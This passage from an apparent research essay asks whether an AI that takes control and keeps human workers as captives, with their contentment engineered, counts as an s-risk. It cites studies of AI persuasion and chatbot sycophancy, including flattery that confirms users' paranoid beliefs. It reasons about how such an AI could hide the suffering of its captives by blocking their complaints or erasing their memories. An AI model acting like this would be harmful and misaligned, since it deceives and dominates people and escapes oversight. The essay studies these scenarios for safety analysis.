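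When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. An optimiser would therefore have to keep repeating a conversation to maintain its effect. An AI that spoke to its mechanics through earpieces could do so all day, but the conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, so we don't know whether the effects of constant talk would build up or whether people would stop listening.

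Changing someone's opinion of a policy also falls far short of making her content with captivity. The people in these experiments had volunteered and had no particular reason to distrust the AI, whereas a captive mechanic would know that the AI speaking to her was her captor. All the systems in these studies influence people only through words, so the results don't show whether drugs or implants would work better.

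### Approval without contentment

A chatbot can win approval without making anyone happier. OpenAI reported that its withdrawn update had fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions as well as flattering people. Sharma and colleagues describe some worse conversations, in which users suspected that relatives, coworkers or government agencies were spying on them and Claude repeatedly told them they were right. A man who becomes convinced that his family is stalking him is probably more frightened, but he may still be grateful to the chatbot for agreeing with him.

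Flattery can also prolong a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people who discussed a real conflict with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right on the study's scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and rated themselves about half a point more likely to use it again. This is a better example of an AI changing people than the therapy experiment, because their view of the conflict changed. But the study measured people's stated intentions soon after the conversation, which are weak evidence of lasting dependence.

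The willingness to return resembles wanting without much liking. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of longer contact with AI, neither of which found a clear lasting benefit to people's well-being. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) mentions a study by Moore and colleagues that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. The study looked at people who had already been harmed, so we can't tell from it how often sycophancy harms anyone.

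Training may lead an AI that needs only approval to make people more distressed, if distressed people rate it highly or keep coming back. An AI that needed people to repair it carefully would have less reason to do this, because frightened or angry mechanics would work badly.

People who are free to leave an AI can limit this influence. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who notice the flattery stop chatting and use the AI only for practical tasks. One user thought loneliness led people to accept the flattery. This is only one person's opinion, but if it is right, a captive isolated by an AI would be easier to influence than the people in these studies.

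## Whether engineered contentment avoids an s-risk

Suppose an optimiser has altered its mechanics, and they now work willingly and say they are happy. An s-risk requires severe suffering on an astronomical scale, so if the mechanics really don't suffer, there is no s-risk, however many of them there are and whatever else the AI has taken from them. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, classifies an AI that fills the universe with unhappy human experiences as a suffering risk. It treats a case similar to the mechanics', in which an AI keeps humans as "pets" and limits their growth without causing immense suffering, as a disaster but not a suffering risk.

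### Choosing among failures

Hedonists, who think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly, could go further and call the altered mechanics' lives good. Sotala and Gloor use a simple scoring system that gives a mostly happy life +1, a mostly unhappy life −1 and never existing 0. A thousand contented mechanics would score +1,000, a thousand miserable ones −1,000 and an empty power station 0. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, would therefore prefer engineered contentment to extinction, and would want the AI to keep as many contented people as it could.

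Suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give special importance to preventing suffering, supports the altered outcome for a different reason. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) gives the example of walking past a house where someone is in torment that we could relieve at no risk to ourselves. It would be hard to think of anything more important to do, and even harder if we were the person inside. If that is right, a drug that ended a mechanic's agony would achieve what matters most, even though she would still be a prisoner.

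Some people with such views think a contented life is no better than no life at all. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, doubts that positive well-being exists and sees nothing bad about a planet that stays lifeless. He presumably would not call it a disaster if contented captives merely missed out on further goods.

Differences between bad outcomes matter little to someone trying to build an AI that does what people want. *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard* mentions that an AI told to end human suffering might kill everyone painlessly, and that one told to make people happy might force heroin on them. Both would be failures of alignment. But *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* proposes looking for safety measures that make particularly bad outcomes less likely, which requires knowing which failures are worse. One forum commenter compared an AI that gets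 rid of all humans with one that copies them into computers and makes them artificially happy. The commenter said the difference may be unimportant for alignment but important to someone trying to influence which kind of misaligned AI we get. A hedonist would prefer the happy copies, while someone who cared only about suffering would be indifferent, provided the copies were certain to be happy.

In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, the psychiatrist Brent Kious takes suffering to be distress at a threat to something a person cares about, and argues that it has no special moral significance. If he is right, curing a mechanic's grief at losing her children while still keeping her from them may leave most of the harm in place. That would make the outcome bad, but not an s-risk.

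### Eight billion people and 68 billion animals

Engineered contentment also fails to meet the scale condition for an s-risk, which depends on the total amount of suffering rather than the number of people. A trillion captives who never suffer add nothing to that total. If people are left unmodified, their suffering can easily be severe enough for an s-risk, but the total may not be large enough.

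By Baumann's standard, present animal farming falls several orders of magnitude short of an s-risk. If an AI kept all of today's people in misery, there would be roughly as many suffering people as there are farmed animals now. An estimated 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012. Most were chickens, and chickens raised for meat live for about six weeks. If all 68 billion animals had lived that long, about 8 billion would have been alive at any moment. The real number is higher, because pigs, cattle and laying hens live longer.

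A person may well suffer more than a chicken. But if "several orders of magnitude" means at least a thousandfold, each person's suffering would have to count for as much as that of a thousand chickens to reach an s-risk. Including wild animals, which Baumann says are the vast majority of sentient beings, would raise the threshold further. A power station with 8,000 mechanics would fall short by a further factor of a million.

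A longer duration could make up some of the difference, since Sotala and Gloor compare an s-risk with all the suffering on Earth so far. If we again ignore wild animals and count only fifty years of farming at today's level, the total is 400 billion animal-years. If a person counts for as much as one chicken, eight billion people in constant misery would match that total in fifty years and exceed it a thousandfold in 50,000 years. If a person counts for as much as ten chickens, exceeding it a thousandfold would take 5,000 years. Most of the forecasts of how long an AI would depend on human workers range from a few years to several decades. Keeping useful people miserable would therefore be an s-risk only if the optimiser also kept vast numbers of them or kept them for a very long time.

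Knutsson also treats the ability to create new beings on a large scale as a basic risk factor. If the number of lives is fixed, they may be horrible and very long, but the misery is still limited compared with what would be possible if someone could create vastly more of them. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> digital minds, which is more than a quadrillion for every person now alive. Such minds are no use to an AI that needs human physical labour, but one that needs human judgement might copy the people who supply it.

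Sotala and Gloor also chart disasters by severity and by how many people they affect, with a "global hellscape" as the worst entry. Eight billion people in torment would seem to belong there, yet by the figures above they might not meet the scale condition for an s-risk. That would mean only that there are too few of them, not that their condition is tolerable.

### How compliance could hide suffering

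So far we have assumed that the altered mechanics are as content as they seem. But the optimiser needs their repairs, and a mechanic who suffers without showing it may repair a turbine as well as one who doesn't suffer. Severe suffering could continue unseen in several ways.

The optimiser could stop people from expressing their suffering. Glannon (2016), in *The Value and Disvalue of Consciousness*, discusses patients who become aware during surgery and people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Surgical patients often receive a drug that relaxes their muscles, so someone who wakes may be unable to cry out. An AI that needed a mechanic's work couldn't paralyse him, but it might find a way to block only weeping and complaint. This could be simpler with digital minds, whose owner might only have to remove an output channel. The Center for Reducing Suffering's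 *Non-Negligible*, a defence of taking s-risks seriously, includes among its examples trillions of digital minds "unable to advocate for themselves".

An optimiser could also remove people's memories of suffering. *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* (Salis and Brenna, 2022) describes how anaesthesia combines pain relief with prevention of memory, but under conscious sedation the amnesia may be complete while the pain relief is not. An AI might let a turbine mechanic suffer through every shift and erase her memory of it each evening. She would sincerely say that she had never been unhappy there, and she would come to work without dread. It might be difficult to erase the shift without also erasing what she had learned about the turbine.

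If the AI made a mechanic want her rewards more without making her like them more, she could look eager while getting no pleasure from them. Her craving would not necessarily be severe suffering, but it might become so if it were constant.

The alteration might also remove only part of her suffering, and philosophers disagree about which part matters. In *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, Brady defends the view that a person suffers when she has an unpleasant experience and wants it to stop. On that view, lobotomy patients who still felt pain but said it no longer bothered them would seem not to be suffering from it. On a rival theory, suffering is feeling bad overall, so a mechanic who felt dreadful but no longer minded would still be suffering. Whether the alteration avoids an s-risk could therefore depend on which theory is correct.

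An optimiser might well remove a mechanic's wish for a bad feeling to end and leave the feeling itself, because the wish is what makes her put down her tools. Brady rejects the rival theory on the ground that when we look inward, we can't find a single feeling common to all suffering. This is a good reason to doubt that grief and toothache share one ingredient, but a weaker reason to think that someone who feels terrible is not suffering once an AI has removed her objection to the feeling.

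### One per cent of a trillion

Even a reliable alteration will sometimes fail. If an optimiser kept a trillion altered people and the alteration failed for 1% of them, ten billion people would be left in severe distress, more than are alive today. The table compares this and some other cases with the roughly 8 billion farmed animals alive at any moment, counting one person as one animal.

| People kept | Alteration fails for | People suffering | Compared with farmed animals now |
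|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1% | 100 million | About an eightieth |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 10 billion | 1.25 times |
| 1 trillion | Everyone | 1 trillion | 125 times |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1% | 10<sup>23</sup> | More than 10 trillion times |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | One in a billion | 10<sup>16</sup> | More than a million times |

Suffering in 1% of a trillion people is not clearly an s-risk by Baumann's standard. Each person's suffering would have to count for as much as that of 800 farmed animals to reach a thousandfold increase. With 10<sup>25</sup> minds, though, an alteration that worked for all but one in a billion would still leave an s-risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that a disaster affecting a tiny fraction of a huge population could be astronomical. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* counts a future with 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy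 beings and 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones as an s-risk, even though only one being in ten billion is unhappy.

The optimiser would correct only the failures that affected its output. Suppose nine billion of the ten billion sufferers work badly or disrupt others, and the optimiser operates on them again or kills them. The remaining billion suffer but work normally, so it has no reason to look for them. An outsider who visited afterwards would find hardly anyone complaining, because the remaining sufferers would be those whose suffering was hardest to detect.

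The failures might also happen together. If the AI uses one design for everybody, a 1% failure rate could mean a 1% chance that the design fails for the whole trillion. Most likely nobody would suffer, but the expected number of sufferers is still ten billion.

On the simple calculus, a classical utilitarian would accept the trillion lives with scattered failures, since 990 billion happy lives minus 10 billion unhappy ones leaves 980 billion. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would reject them if the failures were as bad as torture. Knutsson's argument depends on who bears the risk. He thinks it especially wrong to risk great harm to people who haven't consented in order to give others a "pure benefit", meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. Creating a trillion people whose happiness required ten billion others to suffer would be a clear example.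 Altering people who already exist and would otherwise be miserable is easier to defend, because it relieves something bad even if it sometimes fails.

The possibility of failure also affects the choice between misaligned AIs. Someone who cares only about suffering would be indifferent between guaranteed contentment and an empty universe, but would prefer the empty universe if some of the altered people might suffer.

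### Telling relief from silence

The mechanic's statement that she is content is poor evidence if the AI has altered what she says. So is any other behaviour the AI used to choose the alteration. If it tried a hundred versions and kept the one that made mechanics smile most, their smiles are weak evidence that they are content, because the AI selected for smiling.

Signs that the AI had no reason to change are more informative than what a mechanic says. Relieving her distress at its source should change many things at once, including her sleep, appetite, stress hormones and expression when alone, whereas silencing her may change only her speech. Suppose, as an invented example, that relief and silencing are equally likely. Nearly all mechanics would say they were happy in either case, so saying so is almost no evidence of relief. If 90% of relieved mechanics sleep normally but only 30% of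 silenced ones do, finding that a mechanic sleeps well raises the probability of relief from 50% to 75%. Several independent signs could raise it much further, although none is reliable alone and, as with the caged hens, behaviour and stress hormones may conflict.

Researchers could also test the same drug or implant on volunteers who were free to complain. If the volunteers reported relief, that would be good evidence that the captives felt it too, provided the AI had given the captives nothing else. Inspecting the captives' brains might reveal a further change that affected only speech or memory.

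Another test is to reverse the alteration in a few people and ask them what it had been like. If they said they had been in agony and unable to say so, we should probably believe them. If they said they had been fine, we should be less sure, because someone who had suffered but couldn't remember it would give the same answer. Reversing it for an hour during a shift would help, since the mechanic could describe what she had felt a minute earlier.

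People's choices may not show how they feel. A mechanic who presses a button to keep her implant running may be enjoying it or only craving it. Sotala and Gloor take people's willingness to die as evidence that some conditions are worse than death. They cite a survey in which most seriously ill hospital patients rated being unable to get out of bed as worse than death, and they note that some people choose euthanasia where it is legal. But an optimiser has good reason to remove the wish to die, so a low suicide rate among altered people would be weak evidence of how they felt.

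The optimiser would have no reason to run these tests, because it doesn't need to know whether a mechanic who works well has stopped suffering or only stopped reporting it. The tests could help only people who studied the methods before an AI took control, or who reached its captives afterwards.

### Whether "s-risk" should cover lost agency

Nobody seems to have proposed redefining "s-risk" to include the loss of agency, although Towell in effect used it that way when he applied it to people in continuous artificial pleasure. Others have introduced separate terms, such as "downside risks". Gloor, quoted by Knutsson, defines these as events that would bring about disvalue on an unprecedented scale, including kinds of disvalue other than suffering. This definition would cover contented captives if their condition is bad in itself.

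Ziesche and Yampolskiy's *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe* calls another category "i-risks", after *ikigai*, a Japanese word for a reason to live. IAI's *The Japanese philosophy that could save us from AI* describes the danger as AI depriving people of their sense of purpose. This description fits people left idle by machines better than it fits the mechanic, who may feel she was born to repair the turbine.

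The term "existential risk" already seems to cover permanent captivity, especially when it is defined to include an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) takes this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord.

A broader meaning of "suffering" would also widen "s-risk" without changing its definition. Corns and Colburn (2024), in *How can an understanding of agency be helpful in alleviating suffering?*, define suffering as a significant disruption of agency. They say that isolation or a lack of education can make people suffer even without any unpleasant experience. If that is right, someone lying in unbroken artificial bliss suffers severely, and enough people in that state would be an s-risk.

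However, this would not clearly cover every contented captive. Corns and Colburn use "agency" broadly, for doing things successfully in one's environment, from breathing to working and forming friendships. A rewired mechanic who plans her repairs well and gets on with her crew may have much of it. She has lost something closer to what they call autonomy, which means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and they treat that separately. They are writing about health care, where the two can conflict. Strong opioids may let a dying patient rest but stop her from talking to her family, and Corns and Colburn think the choice should reflect her own values. The mechanic's owner doesn't ask about her values, and could change them even if it did.

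Brady argues that suffering can't be defined simply as a disruption of a person's agency, because some suffering is part of acting well. Remorse, for example, is painful, but it is an appropriate response to having done wrong and moves a person to make amends. If his argument succeeds, contented captives don't suffer in any sense relevant to s-risks, however much agency they have lost.

A wider definition of "s-risk" would also lose some of the agreement the current one has. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* describes preventing s-risks as common ground between moral theories that disagree about much else, because they all have reason to prevent vast disasters whose victims are very badly off. But they don't all agree that a happy captive is badly off. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach defines "existential risk" by a loss of value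 that depends on ethical assumptions most people don't share. A definition of "s-risk" that included lost agency would invite the same objection from anyone who thought contentment was enough.

An earlier version of the Alignment Forum page counted a universe full of mildly unhappy experiences as an s-risk, but a later one requires intense suffering. A narrower definition also helps the Center for Reducing Suffering's case for taking s-risks seriously. The Center argues that many independent routes lead to astronomical suffering, so the chance that at least one happens may be high enough to worry about even if each is improbable. Counting contented captivity as another route would raise that chance, but only by including an outcome that some people would choose over extinction.

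## Whether engineered contentment is a harm of its own

Suppose the alteration works perfectly, so that the mechanics sleep well, hide no distress and would all stay if the AI opened the gates. Anyone who still thinks the AI has harmed them must identify a harm other than suffering. Philosophers have suggested several things people could lose without feeling the loss, including contact with reality, desires of their own and freedom from a master. They have also argued for years about whether farmers should breed animals that suffer less, which is the closest they have come to a full debate about a case like the mechanics'.

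### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they want. A user floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain, convinced that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He thought we want to do certain things, not just feel that we are doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. And we want contact with a reality that nobody has made for us. If he was right, hedonism is false, because life in the machine could feel better than any other life and still lack something that matters.

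The example fits a person in constant artificial bliss much better than it fits a contented mechanic. The mechanic does repair the turbine, and her crewmates exist, but she has no say in what kind of person she is. Nozick briefly considered a "transformation machine" that would turn people into whoever they wished to be. Her case is closer to that, except that the AI chose who she would be.

Nozick's argument relies on people's reluctance to plug in, which may have other causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses several, including a failure to imagine what it would be like to forget having entered the machine, and a bias towards the status quo. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by asking people whether they would leave if they learned that they had been living in a machine all along. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education,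 54% of those told nothing about their real lives chose to leave, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

De Brigard concludes that people value the life they already have, even if it is virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them. But people may still care about reality, since someone who prefers a simulation to a prison may just care more about staying out of prison. Attachment to the status quo also can't explain why over half of those who knew nothing about their real lives gave up the only life they remembered. All the participants were students answering a questionnaire with nothing at stake. Still, the results suggest that reluctance to plug in is weaker evidence against hedonism than Nozick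 supposed, because some of that reluctance is probably a dislike of change.

The same dislike could distort both our judgement of the mechanic's life and her own. We may recoil from becoming like her partly because we would have to give up the lives we have. If someone offered to restore her old mind, she might recoil for the same reason, so her refusal wouldn't show that her new life was better.

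### Wants that shrink to fit

An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk to fit what a person is allowed to have. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), illustrates the idea with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasts the fox with someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox's preference changes without his choosing or noticing it, and only because the grapes are out of reach.

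The economist Amartya Sen saw people's adaptation to deprivation as a serious problem for measuring welfare by satisfaction. He cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so their answers more likely reflected low expectations than better health. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar acceptance in Jayamma, a woman who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less than men earned, with no prospect of promotion. A government that aimed only to satisfy people's preferences would do the least for women like these because they ask for so little.

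By that measure the AI would be an excellent ruler, since its mechanics want nothing that it doesn't give them. Their contentment is more suspect than the fox's, because his change of heart at least spares him disappointment, whereas the AI shrinks the mechanics' wants to get more repairs. If Jayamma's acceptance of her wages is poor evidence that they are fair, contentment that the mechanics' captor installed is even poorer evidence that their conditions are good.

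Critics object that this reasoning is paternalistic, because it lets outsiders dismiss what a satisfied woman says about her own life. Everyone's wants adapt to some extent, often for the better. If a man loses his sight and comes to love music, it would be insulting to tell him that the love isn't really his. Nussbaum answers that governments should give people real opportunities and leave them free not to use them. A person with plenty of food can still fast, and offering Jayamma training and equal pay doesn't override anything she wants.

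This answer works less well for the mechanic. A rescuer could open the gates, but she would stay inside. To give her a real chance of wanting something else, he would have to alter her brain again, against her wishes, as the AI did. Paternalism is therefore a stronger objection to undoing engineered contentment than to condemning it, so we can think that the AI wronged her and still doubt that anyone may now change her back.

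### A kind master

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about this ask how to make sure a future AI will be kind. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks kindness would not solve the main problem, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets".

Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to respect what the people affected think is in their interests. A government that taxes its citizens doesn't dominate them if they can challenge the tax and remove the government. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still dominated, because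 the master could change his mind.

One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was good for people. Sparrow replies that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest it and, in the last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. Nobody could overthrow an AI clever enough to defeat every attempt to limit it. He argues that people would remain at an AI's mercy even if its designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, because it would still be able to. In his view, only an AI that was unable to act against people would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence.

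Sparrow admits that the guaranteed case stretches republican intuitions to their limits, and many people will disagree with him about it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that someone might deny that unexercised power over people disempowers them, and concentrates on domination that an AI exercises. The mechanics' case doesn't depend on this dispute, because the AI has already interfered with them about as deeply as possible.

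A more damaging reply is that miserable and contented mechanics have the same master with the same powers. Domination explains what is wrong with keeping them captive, but it doesn't obviously explain what is wrong with making them content. Making them content also removes any wish to contest the AI's power, so they will never test how far it would let them go. A miserable mechanic can still complain, bargain or plot, even if she will probably fail.

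The alteration also makes the domination harder to detect. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail it under a superintelligence, because they would always be trying to please the superintelligence. But the test is reliable only if people can recognise their own position. An altered mechanic might look into the AI's camera without fear and still be as dominated as before.

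Someone who rejects Pettit's theory can still reach the same conclusion. Isaiah Berlin, who defended freedom as the absence of interference, saw that it can't simply mean having no frustrated desires. If it did, a tyrant could free people by conditioning them out of the desires he didn't intend to satisfy. Berlin concluded that a person's freedom depends on which options are open to her, whether or not she wants to take them. On this view, the options closed to the mechanic limit her freedom even though she never tries to take them.

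### Breeding discontent out of animals

Most people dislike the idea of breeding blind hens, but if the hens really suffered less, the leading theories of animal ethics would give little reason to object. The philosopher Paul Thompson set out this dilemma in 2008. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement*, a later paper in the debate, describes his distinction between two approaches. Scientists could "build up" by growing meat from cells, which troubles few people, or "dumb down" by starting with a whole animal and removing a capacity. Adam Shriver has defended a "dumb down" proposal, based on experiments with genetically altered mice that seem to feel pain without finding it unpleasant. He wants farmers to replace their livestock with animals altered in the same way.

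Clare Palmer has argued against the obvious objection that a breeder deprives a blind hen of her sight. If the hen is blind from conception, she has lost nothing, because a different choice by the breeder would have produced a different hen and she would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and usually discuss it with human examples. In one, a woman with a temporary illness conceives at once, knowing that the child will probably have a disability, when she could have waited three months and had a healthy one. Most people think she should have waited. But the child she has is glad to be alive and could not have been born later, so it is hard to say whom she has harmed. By the same reasoning, the breeder can't claim to have done the blind hen a favour by sparing her a sighted hen's life.

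Sandøe and colleagues, who include Palmer, defend the view that only the feelings of the animals and anyone else affected matter. They point out that someone who cares only about welfare could still oppose using blind hens, even if it would be better than present farming, if it would delay better housing. They also think that immediate disgust is a sensible everyday guide, since quick technical fixes for complicated biological problems usually fail. But they think a person who still objects, on reflection, to a change that really does help the animals should give a reason.

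Sandøe and colleagues find that other theories struggle to supply an objection to breeding blind hens. Rights protect animals that already exist, so they forbid blinding a sighted hen but not breeding a blind one. A theory that counts satisfied preferences may be even more permissive than hedonism. If breeding removes a desire that hens used to enjoy satisfying, a hedonist can regret the lost pleasure, but on the preference theory no desire goes unmet. Someone could instead hold that a hen lives badly if she can't do what hens naturally do, but they doubt that this can matter if it makes no difference to her or to anyone else. John Hadley adds that any disenhanced animal that is still conscious will have some preferences left, and these can still give us moral obligations.

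In *For their own good?*, Monsó and Hintze give the fullest account of what an animal might lose. They imagine a pig, Wilbur, whom engineers alter as an embryo so that he can never have an unpleasant feeling. He would otherwise have grown into an ordinary pig, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise. They agree that he would be better off than pigs on present farms, but think he could never have a really good life.

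Some of Wilbur's losses should concern even a hedonist. People enjoy being completely absorbed in a skilled task, a state psychologists call flow, which lies between boredom and anxiety. Monsó and Hintze speculate that a creature must be capable of both to reach it, and if so, Wilbur would miss out on it. Other losses matter only if some things are good apart from the pleasure they bring. Wilbur couldn't miss a companion who died. He might not help one in trouble either, since rats given an anti-anxiety drug were far less likely to free a trapped rat, though they still opened a container to get chocolate. Monsó and Hintze also regard a farm animal that escapes or refuses to cooperate as expressing a view about its treatment. Wilbur would never protest in this way because he would have no such view.

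Murphy and Kabasenche (2018), in *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context*, object that the thinking behind such projects follows what the ecofeminist philosopher Karen Warren calls the "logic of domination". On Warren's account, people justify oppression by ranking some beings above others, by dividing the world into opposites such as mind and body and valuing one side more, and by assuming that the superior may rule the inferior. Murphy and Kabasenche see this pattern when a farmer treats an animal's capacities as disposable and his own methods as fixed.

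Lobotomy has been cited as a human precedent for engineered contentment. About 60% of lobotomy patients in the United States were women, although men outnumbered women in state hospitals. Of Walter Freeman's first 20 lobotomy patients, 17 were women. Psychiatrists believed that a woman could return to domestic life after the operation more easily than a man could return to a career.

The history is a good reason to be suspicious when powerful people offer to remove capacities from weaker ones. It doesn't show that such a change is always bad for the one who undergoes it, and Murphy and Kabasenche concede that a lobotomy may occasionally have been better for the patient. They answer the non-identity problem by judging the agent's motives. A farmer who wants his animals to feel better only if production doesn't fall is not acting mainly for their sake, even if no particular animal is worse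 off. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* points out that a company's scientists may not share its motive and may simply want to reduce suffering. This complication doesn't arise with an optimiser, because it has only one motive. But selfish motives can still produce real benefits. An employer who buys a worker spectacles only so that she makes fewer mistakes has still improved her sight.

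### From hens to mechanics

As in the animal debate, whether altering people is an improvement depends on what we compare it with. The mechanics' contentment seems better than misery in the same power station, but worse than a life with short hours and the freedom to leave. An AI that chose to alter them could have changed their conditions instead.

The losses Monsó and Hintze describe would probably be greater for people, whose friendships and plans are more elaborate than a pig's. A mechanic who can no longer miss her daughter has lost part of loving her. How much she loses depends on the method. Raising her baseline mood might leave her able to feel mild sadness and notice when a crewmate is in trouble, while a drug that blocked every unpleasant feeling would not.

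Other parts of the debate apply less well to an optimiser. The warning that blind hens would delay better housing makes sense because campaigners can improve farms, but no such argument would persuade an optimiser. The warning does apply to people before an AI takes control, because they might work less hard to prevent a takeover if they believed its captives would be happy.

Unlike a hen, a person can also have an opinion about what sort of creature she would like to be, so she can consider an alteration in advance and refuse it. She may want to go on grieving, or prefer a hard life with her own mind to an easy one without it. If she is altered anyway, she has a complaint that no hen could have. This applies most clearly to people who were already adults when the AI took control.

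### An adult with plans and a child without them

A mechanic whom the AI captures at forty already has aims. She wants to get home, see her children grow up and perhaps never look at a turbine again. The AI removes these aims rather than persuading her to give them up. The non-identity problem doesn't excuse this operation, because she existed before it and would have gone on existing without it. Theories of rights forbid it as clearly as they forbid blinding a sighted hen.

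If the AI designs a person before conception to be happy in the power station, she has no earlier aims for it to override. If her life is worth living, it is hard to show that designing her harmed her, since she would not otherwise have existed. The AI may still wrong her after her birth, for example by punishing her if the design fails and she tries to leave. Some philosophers would add that creating her is worse than creating a freer person in her place, although nobody is worse off as a result. Murphy and Kabasenche reject that idea because they can't make sense of a harm to no one.

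A child conceived in the ordinary way whom the AI conditions from infancy falls between these two cases. She would have developed wants of her own, so the AI has taken something from her, as the engineers did from Wilbur, though it has taken her future rather than a plan she already had. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which adults can violate by closing off choices before the child is old enough to make them. All parents close off some choices, but most can't prevent a teenager from rejecting what they taught her, and the AI's conditioning is meant to prevent that rejection.

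The harm is therefore clearest in the first generation, when the AI can only alter people who are already adults. Later it could replace them with workers it had designed or conditioned from birth. These workers would be just as captive, but with each generation it would be harder to identify an earlier self that the AI had overridden.

For an altered adult, we also have to decide which of her judgements counts. She would call the operation a disaster beforehand, but she is grateful for it afterwards. As with Alice and her AI assistant, we can't use arithmetic to decide which self to believe. If we always sided with the earlier self, we would condemn treatments that people resist but are later glad of. Always siding with the later self would justify any alteration that also made the person grateful for it.

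There is good reason to discount the mechanic's gratitude, because the AI would have produced it whatever else it had done to her. If it had made her love digging trenches, she would have been grateful for that. Her approval is therefore evidence only that the procedure worked. When someone takes up running and comes to love it, her approval is some evidence about running, because she could have ended up hating it.

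Her earlier objection has limits too, because she couldn't know how her new life would feel. But her objection needn't have depended on predicting that. A mother might refuse a drug that would stop her missing her children, even if she knew she would feel better on it. It seems reasonable to trust the woman's later judgement about how her life feels and her earlier judgement about what the AI took from her. The two are compatible, because she can have a pleasant life and still have lost something she had good reason to want to keep.

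### A catastrophe that nobody minds

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. He divides these dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. Hardly anyone wants the first kind, but people can't coordinate to escape it. In the second, a small group forces its preferred world on everyone else. In the third, people want the world they have, although it falls far short of what it could have been. Contented servitude resembles both of the last two, because the AI enforces it by making people want it.

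Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could disempower people: domination, which is illegitimate power over them; incapacitation, which is the loss of their ability to build flourishing lives; and disenfranchisement, which is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Contented mechanics are dominated and disenfranchised. Whether they are incapacitated depends on whether a person can flourish in a life that someone else designed. Bales also mentions that an AI could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people want and believe. If people wanted only what an AI had made them want, they could still vote on every question, but self-government would have lost its purpose.

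A mechanic devoted to her turbine has a strong sense of purpose, so she may be safe from i-risks in the sense Ziesche and Yampolskiy describe, a loss of purpose. Her work still has hardly any meaning under Monsó and Hintze's stricter definition, which says a creature's life has meaning when its own actions add something of value to the world. Repairs that power a paperclip factory add very little, though she might find some meaning in looking after her crew.

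The dystopia must also be permanent to be an existential catastrophe, and contentment makes permanence more likely. Miserable captives look for weaknesses in the AI's control and will use any they find, but contented ones don't. If the AI has altered everyone, nobody is left who wants to object, so a mistake in its idea of a good life could last as long as the AI does.

Engineered contentment might not outlive the AI. Drugs run out, and children don't inherit the effects of surgery, so each new generation would be born with ordinary wants until the AI changed them. If the AI broke down after two centuries, the next children might grow up free, provided the contented adults looked after them and didn't pass on their own outlook. Only a change that children inherit would remove this chance altogether. Extinction leaves no such chance, which is one reason to rank it as worse than engineered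 contentment. But an AI that no longer needs people to maintain it may kill them, in which case their contentment would only delay extinction.

### Ranking three bad outcomes

The table ranks contented servitude, extinction and suffering servitude from best (1) to worst (3). It assumes that the alteration never fails, that extinction is painless, and that the suffering outweighs any pleasure the captives have.

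| View | Contented servitude | Extinction | Suffering servitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Suffering-focused ethics, if only suffering counts | Joint 1 | Joint 1 | 3 |
| Preference satisfaction, if only present preferences count | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Objective-list theories | Usually 1 | Usually 2 | Usually 3 |
| Republican view, by the prospect of freedom alone | 2 | 3 | 1 |

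For a hedonist, contented lives are good, an empty world is neutral and miserable lives are bad. Captivity matters only if it reduces people's pleasure, for example by making flow impossible.

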